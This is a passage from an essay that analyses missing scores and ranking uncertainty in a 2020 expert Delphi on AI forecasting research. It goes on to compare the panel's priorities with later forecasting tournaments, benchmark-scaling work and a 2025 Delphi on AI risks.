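because each missing score is at least 1 and at most 5. For validation, which averaged 4.62 from eight raters, the worst-case bounds are

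(36.96 + 4)/12 ≈ 3.41 and (36.96 + 20)/12 ≈ 4.75.

The question about a minimum viable timeline tied for last place with an average of 3.00 from eight raters, but its average could lie anywhere from 2.33 to 3.67. The possible averages therefore overlap even between the top and bottom of the ranking.

Each missing score widens the range of a question's possible average by a third of a point, whatever the other scores were. As a result, the third-place question, on which targets matter for near-term decisions, has the highest guaranteed average. Eleven people scored it and only one score is missing, so its average must lie between 4.19 and 4.52. Its lowest possible average is higher than the highest possible average of at least 20 other questions. Validation, which four people skipped, is not certain to beat any of them, because it would have come last if all four had given it a 1 and every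 other blank on the sheet had been a 5.

That is implausible, because the four would have to consider something worthless that nearly all of the other eight thought vital, and to rate everything else they skipped highly. The bounds are extreme because they allow every combination of missing scores, however unlikely. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) includes a proof that no valid bounds based on the observed data alone can be tighter if blanks may depend on the missing values themselves.

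Statisticians have disagreed about whether such wide ranges are worth reporting. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, and that by 1977 Cochran had decided the results were too wide to be useful. Manski would still report them, as the one conclusion people can accept whatever they believe about the blanks. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) adds that wide bounds can still settle some comparisons, and the near-term question is an example. But Cochran's complaint seems fair for the methods, because most of them had at least four blanks, and five blanks give a range of 1.67 points on a scale only four points long.

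Assumptions about the missing scores narrow the bounds. Stronger assumptions narrow them further but make the conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". It therefore makes sense to start with weak assumptions.

One weak assumption is that people who skipped a topic would not, on average, have scored it higher than the people who rated it. This allows for panellists who skipped topics they thought unimportant. It keeps the lower bounds the same and reduces each upper bound to the published average. Validation then lies between 3.41 and 4.62 and the minimum viable timeline between 2.33 and 3.00, so their ranges no longer overlap, and validation is certain to score higher than at least eight questions. The assumption could be wrong for a topic that people skipped because they didn't understand it.

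Another is that the missing scores for a topic average within one point of the scores received. The table shows how much this helps.

| Question | Published average (raters) | Worst-case bounds | Missing scores within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating forecasts | 4.62 (8) | 3.41–4.75 | 4.29–4.75 |
| Informing decision makers | 4.54 (8) | 3.36–4.69 | 4.21–4.69 |
| Targets for near-term decisions | 4.48 (11) | 4.19–4.52 | 4.40–4.52 |
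| Most effective performance metrics | 4.26 (7) | 2.90–4.57 | 3.84–4.57 |
| Effectiveness of long-term forecasting | 4.10 (9) | 3.33–4.33 | 3.85–4.33 |
| Better conventions for forecasting questions | 3.30 (10) | 2.92–3.58 | 3.13–3.47 |
| Minimum viable timeline | 3.00 (8) | 2.33–3.67 | 2.67–3.33 |

Under this assumption, validation beats at least 23 questions instead of none. It still overlaps with most of those close behind it, including the one on long-term forecasting. The one-point limit is arbitrary, so we can also ask how far the missing scores would have to differ from the observed ones before a conclusion failed. The comparison with the minimum viable timeline is safe, because the four people who skipped validation would have to give it an average of 1.76 for the two to be level, even if everyone who skipped the timeline question had given it a 5. Validation would fall level with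 long-term forecasting if its missing scores were 0.9 points lower than the observed ones and the missing long-term scores were 0.9 points higher. These differences are large but conceivable when only three or four people skipped each question.

Knowing why a score is missing can also narrow the bounds. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to a survey of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away. If those gaps have nothing to do with HIV status, only the other gaps need worst-case treatment. Suppose the facilitators had learned that two of the four people who skipped validation had simply overlooked it. If those two are assumed to resemble the eight raters, the bounds narrow from 3.41–4.75 to about 4.02–4.68. *A protocol for the development of core outcome sets*, for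 a Delphi on kidney cancer, plans to collect some of this information. Its participants can't submit a questionnaire with blanks, but they can choose "unable to score". The researchers therefore expect no missing data. An expert who chooses that option still contributes nothing to the outcome's average, but the researchers will know why the score is missing.

### Is validation really ahead?

Even a complete set of twelve scores would have left some uncertainty about the order. The usual way to compare two averages is to divide the difference between them by its standard error. Validation has a standard error of 0.74/√8 ≈ 0.26, and long-term forecasting, with a standard deviation of 0.93 from nine raters, has one of 0.93/√9 = 0.31. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

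√(0.26² + 0.31²) ≈ 0.41.

The difference is 0.52, or about 1.3 standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.3 to 1.4. Although validation ranked first and long-term forecasting joint twelfth, this test does not show that the panel considers validation more important.

The scores are not independent, though. Eight people scored one question and nine the other, so at least five of the twelve scored both, and possibly eight did. If someone who scores everything high raises both averages, that part of the variation cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. With *k* shared raters whose two scores have a correlation of *r*, the squared standard error of the difference becomes

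*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂ − 2*krs*₁*s*₂/(*n*₁*n*₂).

With five shared raters and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 0.34 and the difference is 1.5 standard errors. With eight shared raters and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to about 0.2 and the difference is 2.5 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. A negative correlation would increase the standard error. The published tables don't show how many people scored both questions or how their scores were correlated, but anyone with the spreadsheet could quickly find out.

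A standard error also assumes a random sample, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues chose their panel by hand. If we only want to know what these twelve people think, there is no sampling error, and the missing scores are the only problem. If we want to know what all 32 invited experts think, the 24 who gave validation no score are all missing data, and the worst-case bounds are 1.9 and 4.9. If we want to know what experts in general think, we have no list from which to count the missing. Manski points out that statistical imprecision shrinks as a sample grows, but the uncertainty from missing data doesn't, because if people skip items at the same rate, a larger sample has more missing scores as well as more recorded ones.

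Testing one pair of questions as though someone had picked it in advance is also misleading. Thirty-eight questions make 703 pairs, so even if the panel had valued all the questions equally, about 35 pairs would have differed significantly at the usual 5 per cent level by chance.

A better check uses all the questions together. Across the 37 questions with published counts, the squared standard error averages about 0.12, and the variance of the questions' average scores is about 0.17. So as much as two-thirds of the variation between questions could be noise that would change with a different set of raters. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats differences in strictness as noise, even though a strict panellist who scores every question lowers all the averages together without changing their order. The real share could be much lower, but nobody can calculate it without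 the individual scores. Without them, it would be unwise to read anything into the difference between, say, tenth place and twentieth.

### Filling in the blanks

Imputation replaces each missing score with an estimate so that researchers can analyse the table as if it were complete. The easiest estimate is the average of the scores received. If the four blanks for validation become four scores of 4.62, the average is still 4.62. But all four new scores sit exactly on the average, so the standard deviation falls from 0.74 to 0.59, and the number of scores seems to have risen from eight to twelve. The apparent standard error drops from 0.26 to

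0.59/√12 ≈ 0.17.

This adds no information about the four panellists. Doing the same for long-term forecasting would increase the gap between the two questions from 1.3 to 1.8 standard errors.

Filling blanks with the average is especially misleading for topics with very few scores. The two feasibility scores for "statistical forecasting techniques", 5 and 1, average to 3, with a standard error of 2. Filling the ten blanks with 3s reduces the standard error to 0.25, about as precise as validation looked with eight real scores. In the same table, the two people who scored the importance of item response theory must both have given it a 3, because the published standard deviation is zero. The standard error is then zero even before imputation, although ten people gave no score. The worst-case bounds, which are 1.33 to 4.67 for both averages, are a much better guide to what is known than the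 standard errors.

*Multiple imputation*, which Rubin set out in 1987, is meant to avoid this false precision. *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* describes it in three steps. First, the researcher builds a statistical model that predicts the missing scores from the observed ones, and fills each blank with a random draw from the range of values that the model considers plausible. Repeating this gives several completed tables that agree on the real scores and differ on the invented ones. Second, the researcher analyses each completed table as usual. Third, the researcher pools the results. The final estimate is the average of the separate estimates, and its variance, as given in *Bootstrap inference for multiple imputation under uncongeniality and misspecification*, is

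*W* + (1 + 1/*M*)*B*,

where *M* is the number of completed tables, *W* is the average squared standard error within them, and *B* is the variance of the estimates between them. *B* is what mean imputation leaves out. If the tables give very different answers, the missing scores matter a lot, and the pooled standard error grows. Five tables were once considered enough for a modest amount of missing data, but statisticians now often recommend more.

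Multiple imputation adds no precision when the model uses only the eight scores received. The within-imputation variance, *W*, is then about 0.74²/12 ≈ 0.046. With many completed tables, the between-imputation variance, *B*, is about 0.023, partly because the draws vary and partly because the average they are drawn around is itself estimated from only eight scores. The total variance is about 0.068, which gives a standard error of 0.26, the same as for the eight scores alone.

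To add anything, the model has to predict a panellist's missing scores from that person's other scores. For example, if people who value performance metrics also tend to value validation, the model can use their metrics scores to fill in missing validation scores. This can work very well in a survey of thousands, but the 2020 study had twelve people, with up to 134 scores each. A model predicting validation scores could be fitted to only eight people, with 133 possible predictors, many of them incomplete. Seven predictors are generally enough to fit eight scores perfectly, even if they have no real connection with validation, and there are billions of ways to choose seven. The researchers would have to pick a few predictors by judgement or use a model with strong built-in assumptions, such as Fisher's, which summarises each panellist's strictness in a single number.

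Predictive mean matching, a popular alternative, fills each blank with a real score from someone whose predicted score is close. Here it would have at most eight people to draw from. If six of them gave validation a 5, most of the blanks for that item would also become 5s. The model would also have the least data on the panellists who left the most blanks.

Some Delphi researchers limit how much they will impute. *Cross-cultural generalizability of suicide first aid actions* compared eight expert panels, but only 74 items had ratings from every panel. The researchers imputed the missing ratings for items that one or two panels had not rated, which brought the total to 109. A similar limit for the 2020 study, requiring scores from at least nine of the twelve panellists, would keep 24 of the 37 questions and two of the 29 methods. It would exclude the top two questions, validation and informing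 decision makers.

Standard multiple imputation software also assumes by default that scores are missing at random, so the results can still be biased if people skip topics they think little of. Multiple imputation can, however, be used to explore how such skipping affects the results. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* uses "delta adjustment", which shifts the imputed values by a fixed amount and repeats the analysis. The size of the shift is a guess, but it is stated explicitly. For the 2020 study, researchers could lower every imputed score by half a point, then by a whole point, and see which topics kept their places.

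### Could a language model guess the missing scores?

Researchers have begun to ask language models how survey respondents would have answered questions they left blank. Holtdirk and colleagues ran the most careful test so far, with more than five million imputed answers from four public opinion surveys in the United States and Germany. They took samples of 500 people, deleted half the answers to an opinion question, filled the gaps by various methods, and checked whether they could still recover the relationship between that opinion and another variable, usually political ideology.

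In Holtdirk and colleagues' main comparison, the best language model set-up was given 100 similar respondents as examples and produced a probability for each possible answer. It was about as accurate as standard multiple imputation but more overconfident. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the right value 88 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on why the answers were missing, and only 76 per cent of the time on one survey topic. For standard imputation, the figure was about 95 per cent in Rubin's first two cases. It fell to 88 per cent in the third, where people's answers affected whether they were missing, and dropping the incomplete records did just as well. The study was estimating a relationship between two variables, which tends to suffer less from dropped records than an average does. Holtdirk and colleagues tested only models that researchers can download and run, and they acknowledge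 that larger ones might do better.

Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, got a more favourable result. They used a survey of 946 Florida residents about hurricane preparation and hid whole blocks of answers in a non-random pattern. Their language model method had a typical error of 1.44, against 1.50 for the best standard method. But they judged it mainly by how close its guesses came to the hidden answers, which Holtdirk and colleagues found to be a poor guide to whether the completed data support sound conclusions. A method that always guesses the most likely answer can come close every time and still hide how much people disagree. Wang and colleagues themselves found that an average error near zero could conceal large errors in opposite directions for different groups.

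Imputing answers with a language model would be much harder for a panel of AI forecasters than for either survey. The model would have only eleven other people as examples, and five of the 15 original panellists had published nothing on the topic that it could use. It would probably fill the gaps with the standard opinion of people who write about AI forecasting, which would make the panel look more unanimous than it was. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest a more modest role for language models, which is to generate ways the missing answers might differ from the observed ones, for researchers to try in a sensitivity analysis.

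### Reporting an incomplete ranking

The most useful thing researchers can publish after a study like this is the table of individual scores, with one anonymous row per panellist and missing scores left blank. Readers could then fit Fisher's model, count shared raters and test their own assumptions. In a field with 32 known experts, a row of scores might identify the panellist, especially if the table also lists the person's sector. The researchers could leave out such details and ask the panellists' permission, or follow MacKay and colleagues, who altered their grant data enough to prevent identification while preserving its statistical properties.

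Whether or not the rows are public, a report should give each average with its worst-case bounds and number of raters. A second column could give the averages after adjusting for strict and lenient raters. If a topic's rank changes a lot between the two columns, its rank depended on who scored it. Topics with only two raters should probably not be ranked.

A few broad tiers would also represent the panel's view better than a ranked list. For importance, the 38 questions might fall into a top group of three (validation, informing decision makers and near-term targets), a middle group of 25, and a bottom group of ten that averaged below 3.5. A gap of 0.22 points separates the top group from the middle one, but only 0.09 points separate the middle from the bottom, so the researchers should say that the questions on either side of that lower line are practically tied. They could also report how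 often each question reached the top group across a range of assumptions about the blanks. Near-term targets would reach it under almost any assumption, validation under all the plausible ones, and informing decision makers under most of the plausible ones.

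## How the priorities compare with later AI forecasting research

Researchers have had more than six years to work on the topics that the 2020 panel scored, but their choices are weak evidence of whether the scores were right. A topic can attract work because a funder likes it or because everyone else is already working on it, and a neglected topic may be valuable but difficult. Results are better evidence, since a method that keeps outperforming the alternatives probably has some merit regardless of who paid for the test.

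Hindsight also complicates the comparison. The importance scores from early 2020 were judgements about what a very small field should do next, given what people knew then. The five topics discussed here stand out because of later events, so they can't provide a success rate for all 67 items.

### Validating forecasts

The panel's top question, how to validate forecasts, scored 4.62 for importance and 3.84 for feasibility. One of the largest attempts at validation since then is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate forecasting. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known.

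The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
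| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected much slower progress in AI, and the superforecasters were further off. But language models improved on all four measures at around the same time, so this is closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so someone deciding which to trust about AI would reach a different conclusion from the full set than from the AI questions alone.

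In their 2020 agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had similarly recommended studies of forecasts five to ten years ahead, preferably with superforecasters, and suggested checking whether people who are well calibrated over short periods are also well calibrated over long ones. The tournament can't answer that yet, because nobody knows which long-term forecasts are right. Its most accurate short-term forecasters disagreed about long-term risks, and the correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Short-term accuracy therefore does not yet help in choosing between optimists and pessimists, though short-term skill may still be useful for long-term forecasting. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

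A second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly about AI. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered questions for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). One question was whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave this a 60 per cent chance. A quarter of the experts gave it at least 81 per cent, and another quarter gave it no more than 30 per cent.

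When a predicted event happens, a common way to score the forecast is

(1 − *p*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and lower scores are better. On the Millennium Prize question, a forecast of 60 per cent would score 0.16, one of 81 per cent about 0.04, and one of 30 per cent 0.49.

This scoring treats solutions in 2026 and 2039 as the same outcome, so it doesn't measure whether a panel expected the right date. A single event also can't show whether a panel is well calibrated.

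The panel has begun to revise its forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, about nine months apart, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The two groups are now closer together, but this may not mean their forecasts are more accurate, since the answers of Dalkey's students converged faster than they improved.

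Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for RAND in early 2026. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, they concluded that it still lacked resolved forecasts for calibration. They focused mainly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Nobody can score a forecast of AGI's arrival until it arrives, and they warned that accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

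The panel therefore seems to have been right that validation was important, and its feasibility score of 3.84 is defensible. The question on the scoring sheet mentioned historical data and near-term progress, and scoring near-term forecasts has proved feasible. It is also slow, since only 22 per cent of the tournament's questions had answers after three years. More researchers would not have shortened that wait, but if more had started in 2020, there would be more results by now.

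### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments are a good source of forecasts to validate, yet the panel gave them an importance score of 2.99, the third lowest of the 29 methods. Missing scores only partly explain this low rating. Eight people scored tournaments, and if the other four had all given them a 5, the average would have been 3.66, about the same as the average for all methods.

Researchers have since run many tournaments, though not all of them were about AI progress. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly holds contests for AI forecasting systems, or bots, and compares them with professional human forecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots trailed the professionals in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The estimated gap was 11.3 points in the first of these quarters and 20.0 in the last, but the margins of error are too wide to show that it grew.

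*FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 contest with questions about the price of petrol in the United States and the global temperature in March. Contests like this measure how well AI systems forecast. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence against the 2020 panel's scores, which were for methods of forecasting AI itself. The contest results can still help with forecasting AI, since they are data on its progress. Sarma and colleagues cite a projection from a similar benchmark that language models would match superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

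The results of the 2022 tournament support the panel's ratings better. Individual forecasters did not beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The panel had rated extrapolation 4.07 for importance, more than a point above tournaments, which was a sensible order for these questions.

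However, the Forecasting Research Institute points out that the algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks, by contrast, were changing fast. An algorithm also needs a series of past data, which doesn't exist for a question such as whether a government will license AI models.

Tournaments can be valuable even when the forecasts are poor, because they show who tends to be wrong and in which direction. Sarma and colleagues describe one that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Forecasts from Metaculus and from Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated, while a group of superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low. The same bias appeared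 in the 2022 tournament. The panel probably scored tournaments too low, since a field that ranks validation first needs this kind of evidence.

### Item response theory

Item response theory averaged 3.00 for importance and 4.50 for feasibility, but only two panellists scored it.

Educational testers use these models to compare pupils who have sat different exams. In a common version, the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly is

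1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the pupil's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger pupils from weaker ones. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance. If the pupil's ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when *a* is 1 and 95 per cent when *a* is 3. The analyst knows only which answers were right, and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

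*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses a model of this kind. AI systems replace pupils, whole benchmarks replace questions, and a system's score on a benchmark replaces the probability of a correct answer. The model can compare two systems that were never tested on the same benchmark if other systems and benchmarks link them. Fisher's model for strict and lenient raters needs similar links.

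A common scale for benchmarks helps when models score so close to the top of one benchmark that their scores barely show which is better, a problem that has become much worse since 2020. Researchers designed MMLU as a hard test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the language model GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent on it. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 reached 86.4 per cent in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and that many later models scored in the high 80s. A harder benchmark can separate these models, but its scores are on a new scale. Ho and colleagues put old and new benchmarks on one scale, which gave them a long record of progress that forecasters can extrapolate. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a given level of capability needs roughly a sixth as much computing power after one year.

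A single number for ability can mislead if AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. For example, a system might write expert code but fail at simple physical reasoning. Sarma and colleagues describe critics who doubt that general ability is one quantity. Analysts can fit models that estimate several abilities, but they then need more data and lose the simple ranking.

Ten of the panel's twelve members left the importance score for item response theory blank, perhaps because they did not recognise the name, so the result does not show that the panel rejected it. Panellists did value the purpose these models serve. They gave 4.20 to aggregating results into metrics for human comparison, and rated the question of how to aggregate and report metrics the most feasible of all. The two members who scored item response theory were right that it was feasible.

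The panel's score of 3.00 for developing a discipline like psychometrics for AI, which tied for last place, is harder to excuse. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI based on a leading theory of human intelligence, with psychological tests adapted for AI in ten areas. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. But a test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had warned that psychometric methods did not apply to AI progress, so the low score may have reflected doubts that are still reasonable.

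### Language processing

The panel most clearly underrated the question of what impact natural language processing has on AI capabilities, which averaged 3.34 for importance and ranked 32nd of the 38 questions. Natural language processing was then a branch of AI that included translation, search and text generation. Within a few years, language models were the main route to progress in mathematics, programming and much else. They also wrote most of the text of RAND's 2026 report on AI forecasting, while the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

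Missing scores can't explain this result. Nine people scored the question, and even if the other three had given it a 5, it would have averaged about 3.76, below the published average of 3.83 for all questions. The panel was divided, though. The median was 3.6, so at least five of the nine gave it 3.6 or more, and a few very low scores pulled the average down.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the low score interesting after the field's "tremendous recent progress", but not necessarily surprising, because panellists tended to give more general questions higher scores. That explanation is plausible, since a panellist could have read this as a question about one branch of AI among many. Panellists were also not asked how important language models would become, so someone could have given a low score while considering the models very important, because their effects on other capabilities seemed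 already obvious or not a forecaster's job to study.

Timing also counts in the panel's defence, because most panellists had probably proposed their topics before OpenAI released GPT-3. Many other experts also failed to see how far language models would go. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had two more years of evidence and still greatly underestimated progress on MMLU and MATH. A larger panel from the same community as the 2020 one would probably have underestimated language models too.

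The low score still mattered, because anyone choosing a project by rank would have passed over this question for 31 others. At least one panellist had suggested it in the open first round, so the error came from the scoring, not from a failure to identify the question.

### Extrapolation

Six panellists gave extrapolation an average of 4.07 for importance and 4.40 for feasibility. Extrapolation has since become one of the main ways to forecast AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also describe work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by how long a human professional needs to complete it. An AI system's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this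 time horizon doubled about every seven months.

Forecasters can easily extrapolate such a trend. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at nearly five hours. A 40-hour working week is about eight times as long, or three doublings. An AI system would reach that length in about August 2027 if the time horizon doubled every seven months, or in November 2026 if it doubled every four. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the doubling time, and data available in early 2026 already suggested that the time horizon was growing faster than the long-run trend.

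A forecaster also has to choose which trend to extend. One candidate is a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The 2020 agenda warned that researchers did not understand what a given loss implied for a model's performance on future tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued that the hard part of extrapolation was finding an indicator that had enough data and meant something to decision makers. Loss changes smoothly over long periods, but performance on particular tasks, which is easier to interpret, often changes in jumps.

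The panel's high score for extrapolation therefore still looks justified, particularly after the 2022 tournament. Extrapolation is an easy baseline to produce, and any other method should have to beat it. But it can't predict a change in the trend, and the panel gave fairly low scores to questions that might have helped with that. All four questions about modelling AI progress scored below average, including the question of why some metrics improve faster than others, which scored 3.40.

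### RAND's recommendations in 2026

Sarma and colleagues did not score their recommendations, but many resemble items from 2020. The matches in this table are loose, and some recommendations cover much more than the item beside them.

| RAND's recommendation | Closest item in 2020 | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test influential forecasting models independently | Validating forecasts | 4.62 | 3.84 |
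| Link forecasts to strategic choices | Informing decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Evaluate AI capabilities continuously | Judging the quality of a benchmark's signal | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| Monitor many indicators at high frequency | Finding the most useful indicators | 4.10 | 3.89 |
| Track how far AI automates AI research | Immersive observation of AI labs | 3.84 | 3.03 |
| Use forecasts to structure scenarios | Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 4.08 |
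| Standardise forecasting questions | Better conventions for forecasting questions | 3.30 | 3.51 |
| Hold tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away | Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 |

The panel's priorities show some agreement with later recommendations, but it is not very impressive. The panel's top two questions both have counterparts. However, only five of the eight items with counterparts scored above the average for their list in 2020, and more than half of all 67 items also scored above average. Broad topics such as validation would also fit almost any later set of recommendations.

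The disagreement over standard questions is more informative, because there is evidence about it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey, so seven years of attention to the problem had barely reduced it.

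The question format also affected the answers. Some researchers gave the probability of the first event by a fixed year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. The first group's even-chance date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17. The 2020 panel recognised part of this problem, since it gave high scores to finding clear forecasting targets. But it gave better conventions for questions a score of only 3.30, which the survey results suggest was too low.

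In an unusual approach, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel defines AGI by performance and cost, then asks for the probability that more than half of its own panellists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. The vote gives the question a clear answer, but it also makes the forecast partly about what other experts will believe.

Some of RAND's concerns were nearly absent from the 2020 study. Sarma and colleagues worried that AI companies could influence the tests used to judge them. OpenAI, for example, had paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. The 2020 panel considered whether existing benchmarks were useful (3.87), but its list has no question about who should control them. Sarma and colleagues also wanted AI companies to measure how much of their research AI was doing, because outsiders could only guess. The closest item in the 2020 study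 was immersive observation of AI labs, which panellists considered fairly important and hard to arrange.

RAND's list can't settle whether the panel chose the right priorities. Sarma and colleagues say that their review was not systematic and that their priorities can't all be important at once, since some would matter only if progress is slow. Both groups also drew on much of the same earlier research, including Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, so both could repeat its mistakes.

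### Did the agenda influence later work?

Even a perfect match between the agenda and later research would not show that one caused the other. The long reference lists in RAND's 2026 report do not include the 2020 study. Grace and colleagues cite Gruetzemacher in their list of earlier surveys, but for the 2018 survey, which was a separate project.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues thanked Tamay Besiroglu for comments on a draft of the agenda. He later co-wrote several studies for Epoch AI, a research organisation whose public database tracks trends in AI. The database is similar to the shared collection of data on indicators of AI progress that the agenda had proposed. But Besiroglu may have suggested that idea for the agenda rather than learned it from the draft, and the agenda mentioned an existing proposal of the same kind. Anyone who wanted to extrapolate trends would have needed such a collection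 anyway.

Later work that followed one of the agenda's unusual proposals would be better evidence of influence than work that followed a popular one. If someone had run a Delphi study with doctoral students on questions from Metaculus, as the agenda suggested, it would be reasonable to suspect that they had read the agenda. A grant application that cited the panel's scores would be even stronger evidence. Tournaments and benchmark tracking could have grown without the agenda, because AI was improving quickly and many more people wanted to know what would happen next.

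## Larger AI Delphis and their handling of unanswered items

The facilitators of the 2020 study found only 32 experts to invite. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 risks, including fraud, job losses and AI systems that pursue their own goals. This Delphi study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79 per cent) completed all three.

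The study by Saeri and colleagues ranks risks rather than research topics. Experts judged how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who should deal with it, but were not asked how tractable it was. Someone choosing a research project could therefore learn which risks the panel considered worst, but not which ones more research would reduce. The study is still useful to anyone running a similar panel because its designers planned for unanswered items, which the 2020 facilitators largely had not done.

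### The three-round study of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people by email or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 (20 per cent) responded. The other 109 experts came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, so their response rate is unknown. All participants needed at least two years' relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. The paper has 188 authors, many of them panellists, so the prospect of authorship may have encouraged some people to keep answering.

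For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. They also rated how vulnerable 14 industries and seven groups, such as AI developers and users, were to the risk, and how responsible each of the seven groups was for addressing it. Each risk therefore required 28 ratings and two sets of percentages. Covering all 24 risks would have taken 672 ratings and 48 sets of percentages, compared with 134 scores on the 2020 study's sheet.

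In the later rounds, experts could revise their answers after seeing the anonymous comments and histograms of the panel's answers. Under business as usual, the five risks with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between AI developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. The first three averaged 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the fifth averaged 3.44, so their order means little. The average probabilities of catastrophe differ more, at 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities (95 per cent interval 16.9 to 26.4) and 12.8 per cent for false information (8.9 to 18.1).

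A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts may have applied this threshold differently. One wrote that AI scams already exceeded a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion over five years. An expert who pictured a single disaster would probably have given fraud a much lower probability of catastrophe than one who added up everyday losses.

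With pragmatic mitigations, experts' average probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities and from 16.6 to 7 per cent for competition between developers. The size of the fall may not be a reliable measure of tractability because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, the larger risks had more room to fall and experts may have imagined different policies. Even a perfect measure would show what governments and companies could achieve with existing mitigations, not whether new research would help.

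### Letting experts choose their risks

Experts first marked which of the 24 risks they knew about, then rated only those. On average they claimed expertise in 8.4, so about 65 per cent of the possible pairs of expert and risk are empty by design. That is more than the 38 per cent of scores missing from the 2020 study, but it is a much less serious problem because most of the blanks have a known reason and there are far more experts. The smallest group, for environmental harm, had 34 experts, nearly three times the whole 2020 scoring panel. The largest, for lack of transparency in AI systems, had 163.

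These figures are the numbers of people who claimed expertise, so fewer may have answered a particular question. If the scores in both groups are equally spread out, an average from 34 people is a little over twice as uncertain as one from 163.

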